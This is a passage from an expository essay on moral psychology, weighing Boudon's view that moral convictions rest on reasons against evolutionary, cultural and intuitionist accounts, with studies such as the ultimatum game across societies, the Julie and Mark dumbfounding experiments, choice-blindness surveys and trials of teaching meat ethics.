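People adopt whichever belief has the highest total score. Suppose one of Smith's contemporaries is 90% sure that higher pay for miners follows from his general principle of fair reward, and that being true to this principle is worth 10 to him. The belief then scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, and he will hold it unless an alternative scores higher. Agreement with his friends could add to the score. Opp reaches a similar result with balance theory. According to this theory, people find it unpleasant to accept a general norm while rejecting something they think follows from it, and they change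 their minds to remove the discomfort.

Boudon and Betton had already answered a proposal of this kind, which the philosopher Gerard Radnitzky made in 1987. Radnitzky suggested that believing in a flat earth became irrational once it cost more to defend that theory than to accept its rival. Boudon and Betton reply that nobody can estimate the cost without first considering the arguments, such as how a ship's sails disappear over the horizon. The flat-earth theory became costly to defend because the evidence was against it. In the same way, Smith's contemporary would feel uncomfortable rejecting higher pay for miners because he already saw that it followed from his principle, so his discomfort cannot replace that reason.

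Opp also suggests that Boudon should count motives as reasons, so that a man's friendship with someone who holds a belief could be a good reason for him to adopt it. This would make the causal claim easier to defend but much less interesting. A man who condemns queue-jumping only to keep his friends has a motive for his conviction, but that motive does not support the claim that queue-jumping is wrong, so it could not contribute to the justification claim. If people may value anything, wide rational choice theory is also in as much danger as Boudon's theory of explaining every result after the fact. Opp answers that researchers must find out independently what people value, but Boudon could say the same about people's reasons.

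The complaint about selecting reasons is harder to answer. Boudon can reply that his definition requires statements that are acceptable, consistent and without an equally strong rival. This rules out some reasons, since Federer's marriage does not support any conclusion about tennis. But the investigator must still decide which of several respectable arguments a person relied on, and Boudon and Betton admit that nobody can check this for eighteenth-century wages.

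With living people, researchers can change one of the supposed reasons and see whether the conviction changes, much as Mitchell and colleagues did with merit. They could have an actor walk to the front of a queue and tell half the bystanders that he had been there earlier and had left only to help someone who had fallen. Boudon's theory predicts that those bystanders will be less angry than the others, although the delay is the same for everyone. If they were just as angry, a defender of the theory could always look for another reason behind their anger, but then Opp would be right that nothing could count against the theory.

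## Are moral feelings the product of nature or of culture?

Many social scientists would explain the bystanders' anger at a queue-jumper without mentioning anybody's reasons. Naturalist accounts trace moral feeling to human nature, usually to evolution. Culturalist accounts trace it to the norms of the society a person grew up in. Boudon groups the two together because in both, something other than reasons causes moral convictions. If Mary is angry because her ancestors did better in groups that punished cheats, or because her parents taught her to queue, then the arguments she offers at the bus stop may have little to do with her anger.

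### An evolved moral sense

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Moral Sense* (1993) that people everywhere share at least four dispositions: sympathy, fairness, self-control and a sense of duty. He held that cultures add variations to these but did not create them. Wilson defined the moral sense as "an intuitive or directly felt belief about how one ought to act" (quoted in Crisis Magazine's *Thinking About Our Common Morality*). He pointed out that people help strangers anonymously and that parents cannot condition their children to accept just anything. Psychologists have found that a victim of assault on an underground train is more likely to get help when fewer passengers are present. Wilson used this finding to answer those who doubt human sympathy because passengers so often fail to help. Passengers might behave this way if each expects somebody else to step in, but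 not if they are indifferent. The finding is good evidence that the passengers feel sympathy, though it does not show that sympathy is innate.

The philosopher Michael Ruse gave the moral sense a Darwinian explanation. Human beings can survive and reproduce only in societies, and societies need some morality to hold together, so natural selection favoured people with a moral sense. Ruse saw that this leaves something to explain. Mary does not feel a biological urge to disapprove of queue-jumping. She thinks that it really is wrong. Ruse answered that the feeling of certainty is itself an adaptation, since people who took their moral feelings for mere urges would find them easier to ignore. His theory therefore denies the causal claim and also explains why the claim seems true to people who examine their own minds. (Whether such an origin would give Mary grounds to doubt her conviction is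 a separate question.)

Boudon compares Ruse's theory to the neo-Marxist idea of false consciousness, which holds that people attribute their beliefs to illusory reasons and overlook the social forces behind them. He finds neither credible. But people are often unaware of why they have a feeling. For example, sugar tastes good because it fed our ancestors, but people can enjoy a ripe peach without thinking about calories.

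### Seven problems of cooperation

We cannot predict particular norms from a general moral sense, and later naturalists have tried to be more specific. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, holds that people are born prepared to learn certain kinds of moral concern, and that culture then shapes what triggers them. For example, a disposition to avoid disease and parasites might develop into rules about purity. The original list had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Separate and unequal* (2026), the current version has six, because it divides fairness into equality and proportionality.

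Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, object that this list is ad hoc. They derive their own list from game theory, which has identified several situations in which everyone can gain by cooperating. Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that arise in these situations.

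| Problem | Cooperative solution | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives need resources | Help kin | Family values |
| People gain by acting together | Help the group, follow local conventions | Group loyalty |
| Some accept favours and return none | Help those who help you | Reciprocity |
| Rivals want the same thing | Display strength or skill instead of fighting | Bravery |
| One rival is clearly stronger | Defer | Respect |
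| Rivals can divide what they want | Share it | Fairness |
| Somebody already has it | Leave it with them | Property rights |

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the mathematics of helping kin. A gene that makes its carriers help their relatives will spread if

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r measures how closely they are related. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so helping a brother pays if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. For a first cousin, with an r of 1/8, the gain must be more than eight times the loss. Bravery and respect look less like cooperation, but two stags that compare antlers and let the weaker one withdraw are both better off than two stags that fight until one is dead.

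### What ethnographers recorded

The theory predicts that people in every culture will consider these seven kinds of behaviour good. To test this, Curry and colleagues searched ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies from six regions of the world. According to Whitehouse's book *Inheritance*, quoted in Vridar's *universals of morality without god* (2024), the researchers found 3,460 relevant paragraphs in 400 documents, containing 962 moral judgments of the seven behaviours. All but one of these judged the behaviour good. The exception came from a Micronesian island where people admired open theft, apparently because it showed that the thief feared nobody.

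In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to another 196 societies, for a total of 256, using a program that counted words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most of the societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. Counting words is cruder than having a person read the passages, because it shows what a passage is about better than it shows what people thought, but the researchers checked the results against the earlier hand coding.

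These numbers count against the view that moralities differ without limit, but they test the theory less well, because the categories are so broad. A society with blood feuds and a society with courts can both count as approving of reciprocity, and it is hard to imagine a society that disapproves of courage or of helping one's family in general. More specific questions get more varied answers. Curry and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. In another survey, 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, and only 38 considered it a duty.

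The method also cannot find moral rules unrelated to cooperation, because the researchers did not look for them. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* argues that the theory neglects disgust and purity. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases of the kind the researchers used have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, still considers it an open question whether any moral universals exist.

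Even if everyone shared a moral feeling, that would not show that it came from nature. People everywhere believe that fire burns, because they have all had the same evidence. Boudon similarly thinks that people everywhere condemn theft because the reasons against it are available everywhere.

### What societies teach

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, is the usual source of culturalist accounts. In Barrett's summary, he took morality to be the enactment of a society's rules, which he thought serve to hold the society together. Boudon's other example is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Boudon reads Geertz's "Anti anti-relativism" (1984) as a brilliant defence of the view that norms are tacit conventions without an objective basis. This reading makes Geertz more of a relativist than he claimed to be. The paper's title alludes to the Cold War, when a person could oppose the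 anti-communists without being a communist. Geertz mainly attacked scholars who were so afraid of relativism that they appealed to a fixed human nature.

In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller reported better evidence from interviews with Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and Americans in Chicago. The Hindus thought it was a very serious wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Shweder later divided moral concerns into autonomy (harm and fairness), community and divinity, and Haidt then expanded this scheme into moral foundations theory.

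The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups might disagree about facts. If the son's behaviour endangers his father's soul, he is harming his father, and an American who believed this might condemn him as well. This is a strong example for Boudon, because people who share the principle that one should not harm one's parents reach different moral conclusions from different descriptive beliefs. However, the reply does not settle whether culture explains the disagreement, since a culturalist will say that the Hindus believe this about souls because of how they were raised.

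The philosopher Jesse Prinz describes the mechanism more fully in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). Parents punish children, withdraw affection and point out the distress of others, so children come to feel guilty when they break a rule and angry when somebody else does. The emotions are natural but the rules are learned, so one society can feel about eating human flesh roughly what another feels about eating pork. Prinz denies that there are universal moral rules. He adds that even if there were some, they might exist because every society needs to limit violence rather than because people are born with them.

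### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter offers two people a sum of money. The first proposes how to divide it and the second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. But many people propose equal shares. Wilson took this as evidence of a sense of fairness, and Boudon agrees that it refutes the view that people care only about their own gain. However, a selfish proposer who expects people to refuse a low offer should also offer close to half. Refusals of low offers are better evidence, because the person who refuses gives up money.

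Most early participants were students in industrial countries. Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rarely refused even very low offers, while the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half.

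No society behaved as the selfish model predicts, which fits Wilson's claim that concern for others is part of human nature. But the size of the differences between societies fits a culturalist account better. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family, while the age, sex and wealth of individual players explained little.

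Boudon could also find reasons for what the players did. The Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by elaborate rules, so they had reason to treat the money as something to share. In parts of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, which is a good reason to turn one down. But someone who had simply absorbed these habits would play the same way. The researchers compared whole societies and did not vary the players' reasons while holding their upbringing constant.

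### Rules that a teacher can suspend

Turiel's own research suggests that children do more than absorb what adults teach them. He and his colleagues asked children whether breaking various school rules, such as those against hitting a classmate or calling a teacher by her first name, would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even quite young children tended to say that using the first name would then be fine but that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts. If all children draw this distinction, it is hard to explain on the view that morality is whatever one's elders enforce, since the same adults enforce both rules. A naturalist could say that the distinction is innate. Turiel thought that children work it out from experience, by seeing what hitting does to the victim, which is close to a reasons-based account.

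Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged the finding in 2007 because they thought earlier researchers had relied too much on playground harms. They asked adults online about cases such as an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Participants were much more willing to accept the whipping if it took place three centuries ago, when it was common practice. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), the same group of researchers, including Fessler and Barrett, found that adults tended to judge harmful acts less severely when they happened long ago or far away, or when an important person had approved of them.

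So people do not always judge harmful acts as Turiel's theory predicts. But the participants may still have had reasons. An officer who has never heard anyone question whipping is less to blame than one who has, and a participant who calls the officer's act "OK" may mean only that he is less to blame. The distinction between moral and conventional rules also fails for some rules that look arbitrary. Barrett notes that people often moralize such rules, including those about religious clothing, which some consider a duty to wear and others consider socially harmful.

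### Why resent a television presenter's pay?

Boudon's main objection to naturalism is that it explains too little. If natural selection gave people a moral sense, that would explain why they make moral judgments at all, but not why they make a particular judgment in particular circumstances. For example, he observes that people think television presenters earn too much but do not think so of sports stars, some of whom earn far more. He asks whether this difference is genetic, and what reproductive advantage it could bring. His own theory suggests that people judge pay by whether it matches contribution. They can see what a footballer contributes whenever he scores, but may find it hard to say what a presenter does that many others could not do as well.

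*Reasons and biological causes* (León Medina, 2014) gives the best reply, arguing that evolved mechanisms are extremely sensitive to context, so a theory of human nature does not have to predict the same reaction everywhere. It can also make specific predictions. Boudon ridicules a German newspaper for reporting that small children prefer their mother's mother because she can be surer than their father's mother that they carry her genes. But the idea follows from Hamilton's rule, and the same reasoning predicts that the father's father, separated from the child by two uncertain links, will be the least attentive grandparent. Researchers surveying German adults in 1996 found that he was.

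Television pay is harder to explain. Curry and colleagues include skill among the displays that people should admire, which could explain why people are indulgent about athletes' pay. But they also include wit, and many presenters are witty, so the same explanation could apply to them. The theory gives no way to tell in advance which of the seven values applies to a salary negotiation. A naturalist who chooses a value after learning what people think is open to the objection Opp made to Boudon, whom he accused of choosing reasons in the same way.

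León Medina has a stronger argument about where explanations stop. Boudon claimed that once we know a person's reasons, nothing remains to explain, whereas an appeal to instinct or bias leaves a "black box" with unknown contents. But he also admitted that other forces can bias people's reasons. León Medina concludes that Boudon's own explanations contain a black box, because Boudon still has to explain why some reasons strike people as strong. For instance, Smith's argument about miners and soldiers persuades only people who already accept that equal contributions deserve equal rewards, and a naturalist can offer to explain why they accept this.

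Evolution might make certain premises attractive, while reasoning takes people from those premises to the verdict about miners. This would not refute Boudon's causal claim, since mathematicians too reason from axioms they do not prove. But the claim would then cover less than he wanted, because people would hold their most basic moral beliefs for no reason they could give.

Evidence about infants could help show which premises people start with, if researchers keep in mind that a trait can appear very early in life without being innate. León Medina cites the finding that children of 18 months help others without encouragement or reward. He also cites two-day-old babies' preference for their native language. No gene can specify French or Japanese, so these babies must have learned their preference, probably by hearing speech in the womb.

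### Customs, convictions and steady change

Boudon objects that culturalists reduce all norms to customs. People do not regard the Ten Commandments as rules of etiquette, or a minister's corruption as bad manners. He accepts that custom settles a great deal. Forms of politeness vary from place to place and are partly arbitrary, but he thinks they all express the same value, respect for the members of the group. A culturalist can reply that children learn how seriously to take a rule as well as what the rule is. They see adults laugh at one offence and call the police about another. So even if a conviction feels weightier than a custom, it may have the same source.

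Boudon also thinks that "socialization" often explains nothing. León Medina, who is otherwise critical of him, calls this argument demolishing. Saying that people do something because their society taught them to doesn't explain why the practice exists or why they went along with it. Moreover, the son of an alcoholic may become an alcoholic or a teetotaller, and socialization can be used to explain either outcome, so it doesn't predict which will occur.

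*¿Qué teoría de la evolución moral deben escoger los científicos sociales?* (Boudon, 2009) gives an example of the kind of explanation Boudon prefers. In many traditional villages in Africa and Southeast Asia, collective decisions had to be unanimous. Anthropologists had attributed this to a culture in which individuals barely distinguished themselves from the group. The political scientist Samuel Popkin pointed out that a unanimity rule gives every villager a veto. The poorest families survived bad years by gathering leftover grain from other people's fields, and under majority rule their neighbours could have voted to forbid it. Popkin's explanation also accounts for why village decisions took a long time and involved much quarrelling, which would be surprising among people with no sense of themselves as individuals.

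Boudon also objects that culturalists cannot explain why norms change steadily in one direction. Early Germanic law set the penalty for a killing according to the victim's rank, a practice called wergeld, and people did not return to it once they had abandoned it. The French jurist Jean Bodin thought that political power had to be concentrated to be effective, but Montesquieu's principle of separating powers prevailed. After the Second World War, even communist dictatorships called themselves "people's democracies". Boudon argues that if norms were arbitrary conventions, they should change without direction. He thinks that people select moral ideas much as scientists select theories, by keeping the better ones, and that they judge institutions by whether these respect everyone's dignity and vital interests. He finds this thought in Durkheim, who wrote that individualism begins nowhere but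 develops throughout history.

The trend is real in some places and periods, but Boudon's examples do not establish its cause. Wealth, trade and conquest can also push norms in one direction for centuries. He chose ideas that lasted, and any history limited to such ideas will look like progress. He acknowledges that Nazism and communism discredited the nineteenth century's theories of moral evolution. He could answer that such regimes suppressed good ideas without refuting them, as a government might suppress a scientific theory. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim that the best ideas become irreversible much harder to test.

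### Genes and culture evolving together

In *The Ideal of Integrated Social Science*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer calls the distinction between nature and culture highly misleading, and many researchers now study how each changes the other. In the standard example, a gene that let adults digest milk became an advantage once some peoples kept cattle, and it spread among them. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd argue that something similar happened with norms. If people copy the majority and punish those who deviate, a group can maintain almost any rule. Groups whose rules happen to help them cooperate then grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Over many generations, life in such groups favours people who learn norms readily and feel shame when they break them.

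This theory meets both of Boudon's objections better than the theories it combines. It traces the capacity for moral feeling to genes and particular rules to culture, and competition between groups can produce a steady trend. It also explains why rules that look arbitrary can feel binding. But it does little to explain judgments that nobody has taught, such as those about a new profession's pay.

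In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, published in July 2026, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues model why people who can weigh reasons so often adopt rules that forbid it. They note that people easily distinguish an impatient queue-jumper from a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. Yet many rules allow no exceptions. They argue that this is because outsiders often cannot tell a real excuse from an invented one.

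Suppose that a man can save 0.5 by shirking a shared task, and that the trust of the next person he meets is worth 2 to him. He is impatient, and values a future benefit at only 30% of a present one, so that trust is worth 0.6 to him now. Under a flexible norm, people forgive those who seem to have had a hard time, and he has a 40% chance of passing off his laziness as hardship. His expected loss from shirking is then 60% of 0.6, or 0.36. This is less than the 0.5 he saves, so he shirks. Under a rigid norm no excuse counts, he would certainly lose the 0.6, and he does his share. In general, if δ is the weight he gives to the future, γ the cost of contributing, b the value of trust and ε his chance of getting away with an excuse, he contributes when

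δ ≥ γ / ((1 − ε)b) under a flexible norm, and δ ≥ γ / b under a rigid one.

The rigid norm is hard on people who really are ill, because they must either contribute even when it greatly harms them or lose everyone's trust. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore predict rigid norms among strangers, and flexible norms among family and friends and for hardships that anyone can see.

On this model, a conviction that ignores the consequences in a particular case, such as the condemnation of a small theft, can still exist because of its consequences over many cases. But the model does not show that people are unaware of this. A teacher who refuses every late essay because "everybody will have an excuse" understands the argument and keeps to the rule because of it.

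### Observations that could decide between them

A conviction that rests on reasons should change when the reasons change, even if genes and upbringing stay the same, as judgments of fair incomes did in Mitchell's experiment. Shweder's case could be used for another test, by asking Hindus who have stopped believing in souls whether it is still wrong for a son to have a haircut the day after his father dies. If most of them think it harmless, the conviction rested on the belief about souls. If they still condemn it as strongly as their parents do, upbringing is the better explanation.

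Culturalists can also point to children who enforce rules without being given a reason for them. In experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, an adult showed young children how to play a simple invented game. When a puppet played it differently, many three-year-olds protested, even though the children had no stake in the game and the rule was arbitrary.

The clearest evidence that moral feelings are a product of nature would be a moral judgment that depends on something nobody would offer as a reason for it. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported such a case in 2003. They asked people how wrong it is for a brother and sister to have sex. The longer participants had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex while growing up, the more strongly they condemned it in others, though nobody defends the prohibition by citing those years. Evolution could explain this effect, because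 growing up in the same household was a reliable sign of kinship for our ancestors.

For most convictions the evidence is less clear, because an evolved mechanism could also respond to new information. If Mary calms down when she hears that the man at the bus stop had been there earlier, a naturalist can say that her sense of fairness has received a different signal. Facts that our ancestors could not have encountered would provide a better test. Researchers could tell some people that a presenter's programme loses half its audience whenever a substitute takes over, and tell others that the audience stays the same. Boudon's theory predicts that the first group will resent the presenter's salary less. An instinct about audience figures, or a childhood lesson about them, would be hard to accept as the explanation for that difference.

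## Do people reason their way to moral judgments, or find reasons afterwards?

If asked, Mary can say at once why it was wrong for the man to push in, but she may have been angry before she thought of a reason. A post hoc justification is a reason that someone finds after making a judgment and that did not produce the judgment. If nearly all moral reasons are post hoc, the causal claim is false, even if the reasons are good.

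Psychologists have changed their minds about this more than once. Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated the field in the 1970s, asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. He then assigned each person to a stage of moral development based on how they reasoned. Later researchers recast morality as a matter of emotion and unreasoned intuition, but others have since cast doubt on the evidence for that view (Malle and Robbins, *Modern Moral Psychology*, 2025).

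### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral reasoning usually does not cause moral judgment. On his model, Mary sees the man push in and immediately feels that it is wrong. This intuition is automatic, and she is aware of the result but not of any steps that led to it. She looks for reasons only when she needs them, usually because somebody has asked, and then she looks for ones that support her judgment, like a lawyer arguing for a client.

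Haidt calls the model "social" because he thinks reasons matter mainly in how people influence each other. Mary's neighbour may change his mind when she describes the old woman who had been standing there for half an hour, because the description gives him a new intuition. He may also come to agree with her just because his friends do. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment against their own intuition, or change the intuition by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but he thinks this is rare.

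Haidt had several reasons for proposing the model. People evaluate almost everything they see within a fraction of a second. They look for evidence that supports their own side and stop once they find some. They also confidently explain their own behaviour by causes that had nothing to do with it. Moral emotions seem to be a better predictor of behaviour than skill at moral reasoning. Haidt has described the paper as an attempt to link the research of the 1990s to older ideas about the primacy of feeling, including David Hume's.

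This model allows one person's reasons to change another's intuitions, so evidence that arguments persuade people does not refute it. To refute it, researchers would have to show that people often reach their own judgments by reasoning, or that arguments persuade because they are good and not only because they are moving. Cordelia Fine, in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, raised the different difficulty that an intuition may itself be the product of earlier reasoning. For example, a man who once thought hard about prejudice and decided not to laugh at jokes about foreign accents may now wince at them before he has time to think.

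### Greene's two processes

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist, gives reasoning a larger role. He studied two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path, although this would also kill one and save five. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "up close and personal", as in the footbridge case.

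Greene concluded that an automatic emotional reaction against pushing a man to his death competes with a slower process of counting lives. He compares the two processes to a camera's automatic settings and its manual mode. On this account, people who approve of pushing the man have reasoned their way to that judgment, whereas people who say that it would violate his rights are mostly justifying their emotional reaction. Boudon's view is almost the reverse, since he thought that people's strongest moral reasons often do not concern consequences.

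In 2008, Greene's group asked 82 students to judge dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The distraction slowed students down when they approved of sacrificing one person for several, but not when they refused. This is what one would expect if only approval takes effort, but the distraction did not make approval any less common. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys later asked people for an answer under time pressure and then let them reconsider. Most of those whose final answer was to save the larger number had given the same answer at first, so they had not needed slow deliberation to reach it.

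A study by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski also poses a problem for Greene's view. They asked participants to think about the reasons for their choices, and this made people more sensitive to moral norms. If deliberation were mainly a matter of counting lives, it should have made them more sensitive to consequences instead. According to PsyPost's report on the study, the researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning produced the effect. But the result does suggest that judgments based on rights and duties are not just automatic emotional reactions that reasoning would override.

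### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for Haidt's model comes from an unpublished study he conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in 2000. Participants heard about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it a secret, which brings them closer. Most participants said this was wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ended by saying they could not explain why but just knew it was wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. The share of participants who thought the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose only from 20% at the start to 32% at the end.

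If people keep a moral judgment after losing their reasons for it, that suggests the reasons did not produce the judgment, but only if they really lost those reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants had not believed the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100, without asking for a moral verdict. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83), but not that the relationship would remain unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone (20).

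A second study tested whether the interview would change this. Of 28 students, 21 thought the siblings had acted wrongly. The interviewer went through the safeguards in the story and told them it was a given that "no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, and the average number of reasons students offered fell from about 2 to 0.3. At some point, 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's standards. Yet when the researchers then asked the 21 whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all of them said no.

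Many had even given up reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Several students had said that the siblings' act could have done harm, or that incest is wrong in itself, and then dropped these reasons when they heard that no harm was done. But someone who condemns drunk driving because it *could* kill a person does not need to change her mind when the driver gets home safely. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, the students agreed that they should not have dropped their harm-based reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

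In the third study, Royzman and colleagues spread their questions to 53 students over six weeks, so that nobody had to defend an answer they had just given. Only 14 students both accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Three of these 14 disapproved of the act, and only one of them continued to disapprove without a reason.

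These samples are small, and disbelief in the story could itself be a post hoc justification, since people who are disgusted by incest may refuse to believe that it could be harmless. Royzman and colleagues have some evidence against this from an earlier study. People who expected harm were more likely to condemn the siblings, but people who were more easily disgusted were not. A better objection comes from Cillian McHugh and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a distracting task makes dumbfounding more common, according to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of course notes on moral psychology. McHugh's group has also argued that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that one's judgment rests on it. When they counted a reason only if participants had thought of it themselves and applied it consistently to other cases, dumbfounding reappeared.

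The dispute leaves the original result much weaker than it once seemed. Most people who condemn Julie and Mark have beliefs that would support their verdict. But those beliefs may not have produced the verdict, just as the inspection report may not have been why Carla trusted her brother's bridge.

### A survey that reversed its own questions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a way to get people to give reasons for opinions they did not hold. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of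 the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a version underneath in which some statements were reversed. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly opposed email monitoring now appeared to have strongly supported it.

The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers, including two reversed ones, and explain them. Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once, usually assuming they had misread the question, and said afterwards they had sensed something wrong in a few more. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Independent raters who read the transcripts did not know which opinions the researchers had reversed.

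People were more likely to notice a reversal when their opinion was extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals of the strongest possible ratings. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

These people's explanations cannot have been the reasons for their original ratings. This is clear evidence that people can produce sincere moral reasons on demand, and that we can learn little from a fluent explanation about why someone made a judgment. However, the result is nearly as much of a problem for Haidt's view. As Hall and colleagues point out, if people had strong gut feelings about surveillance, the reversed answer should have felt wrong to them. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports similar experiments on political attitudes, suggests that people treat the completed form as evidence of their opinions. They know they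 filled it in and don't realize that answers were changed, so they reasonably conclude that they more likely hold these opinions than made several large mistakes.

### Reading reasons and changing one's mind

Other researchers have tested whether reasons change people's minds. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then read reasons for their own choice, reasons for the other option, or both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small, and in every condition most people kept their first choice. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better. An Iranian study, *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions* (Ahmadi, 2019), reached a similar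 conclusion.

These results do not show that people made their first choice without reasoning. A dilemma has good reasons on both sides, and someone who has already considered the opposing reasons has no cause to change her mind when she reads them again. A doctor who has weighed two treatments may also stick to her choice when a colleague lists the familiar drawbacks. The biased ratings are more worrying, because they suggest that people's choices affected how they assessed the reasons, as well as the reverse.

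Moral judgments also change when nobody has offered a reason. Rehren (2020) asked people to make the same moral judgments more than once, and found that the changes in their answers could not easily be explained as changes of mind in response to reasons. Yet people seem to think that such changes need a reason. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* observes that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but that someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday seems inconsistent unless she can say why. This supports Boudon's distinction between convictions and tastes as an account of how people think they should make moral judgments, though not of how they always make them.

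Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, produced a clearer change by making people notice a conflict among their own beliefs. Participants strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle that in matters of life and death one should do whatever saves the most people. They then considered a case in which nearly everyone rejects doing so, such as a surgeon killing a healthy man to give his organs to five patients. In two experiments, considering the case weakened their endorsement of the principle, and the change lasted several hours.

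A mathematician does the same when she gives up a conjecture because of one counterexample. Haidt could reply that an intuition about the surgeon caused the participants to change their minds. But besides feeling that the surgeon was wrong, they saw that their verdict on him was incompatible with a general principle, and they revised the principle. This required them to recognise a logical relation between two judgments.

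Experiments with AI systems have made it easier to vary the reasons people receive. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice influenced their judgments, though most participants said they would have judged the same way without it. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people followed advice about equally whether or not it came with an argument. Some of what looks like persuasion by reasons may therefore be deference, or people's relief at not having to settle a hard question themselves.

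### Teaching the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested real philosophy teaching in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, because reading a few sentences about an imaginary trolley is not much like thinking seriously about how to live. They divided students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that meat production causes enormous suffering and that our enjoyment of the taste is not a good enough reason for it. These students then discussed the essay for fifty minutes and could watch a short film. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity. The 1,143 students in the analysis knew that different classes had different readings, but not that anyone would look at what they bought for lunch.

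About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts for 495 students who paid with their university cards. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted that purchases would not change. In his earlier research, ethics professors were more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating it about as often.

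Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the trial with 730 students to find out what had made the difference. This time about half the students saw film of factory farms in class.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (all who answered twice) | 37% | 54% |
| Larger purchases containing meat, students who saw the film | 51% | 37% |
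| Larger purchases containing meat, students who did not | 50% | 47% |
| Larger purchases containing meat, students not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

Opinions changed just as much without the film, so the students did not need to see suffering animals to be persuaded. The film may have mattered for purchases, though, because the small fall in meat buying among students who had not seen it could be due to chance. The fall was slightly clearer (from 30% to 25%) when the researchers counted snacks as well. The teachers' own eating habits do not explain the result. In the first trial, all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, but in the second, students with meat-eating teachers also bought less meat.

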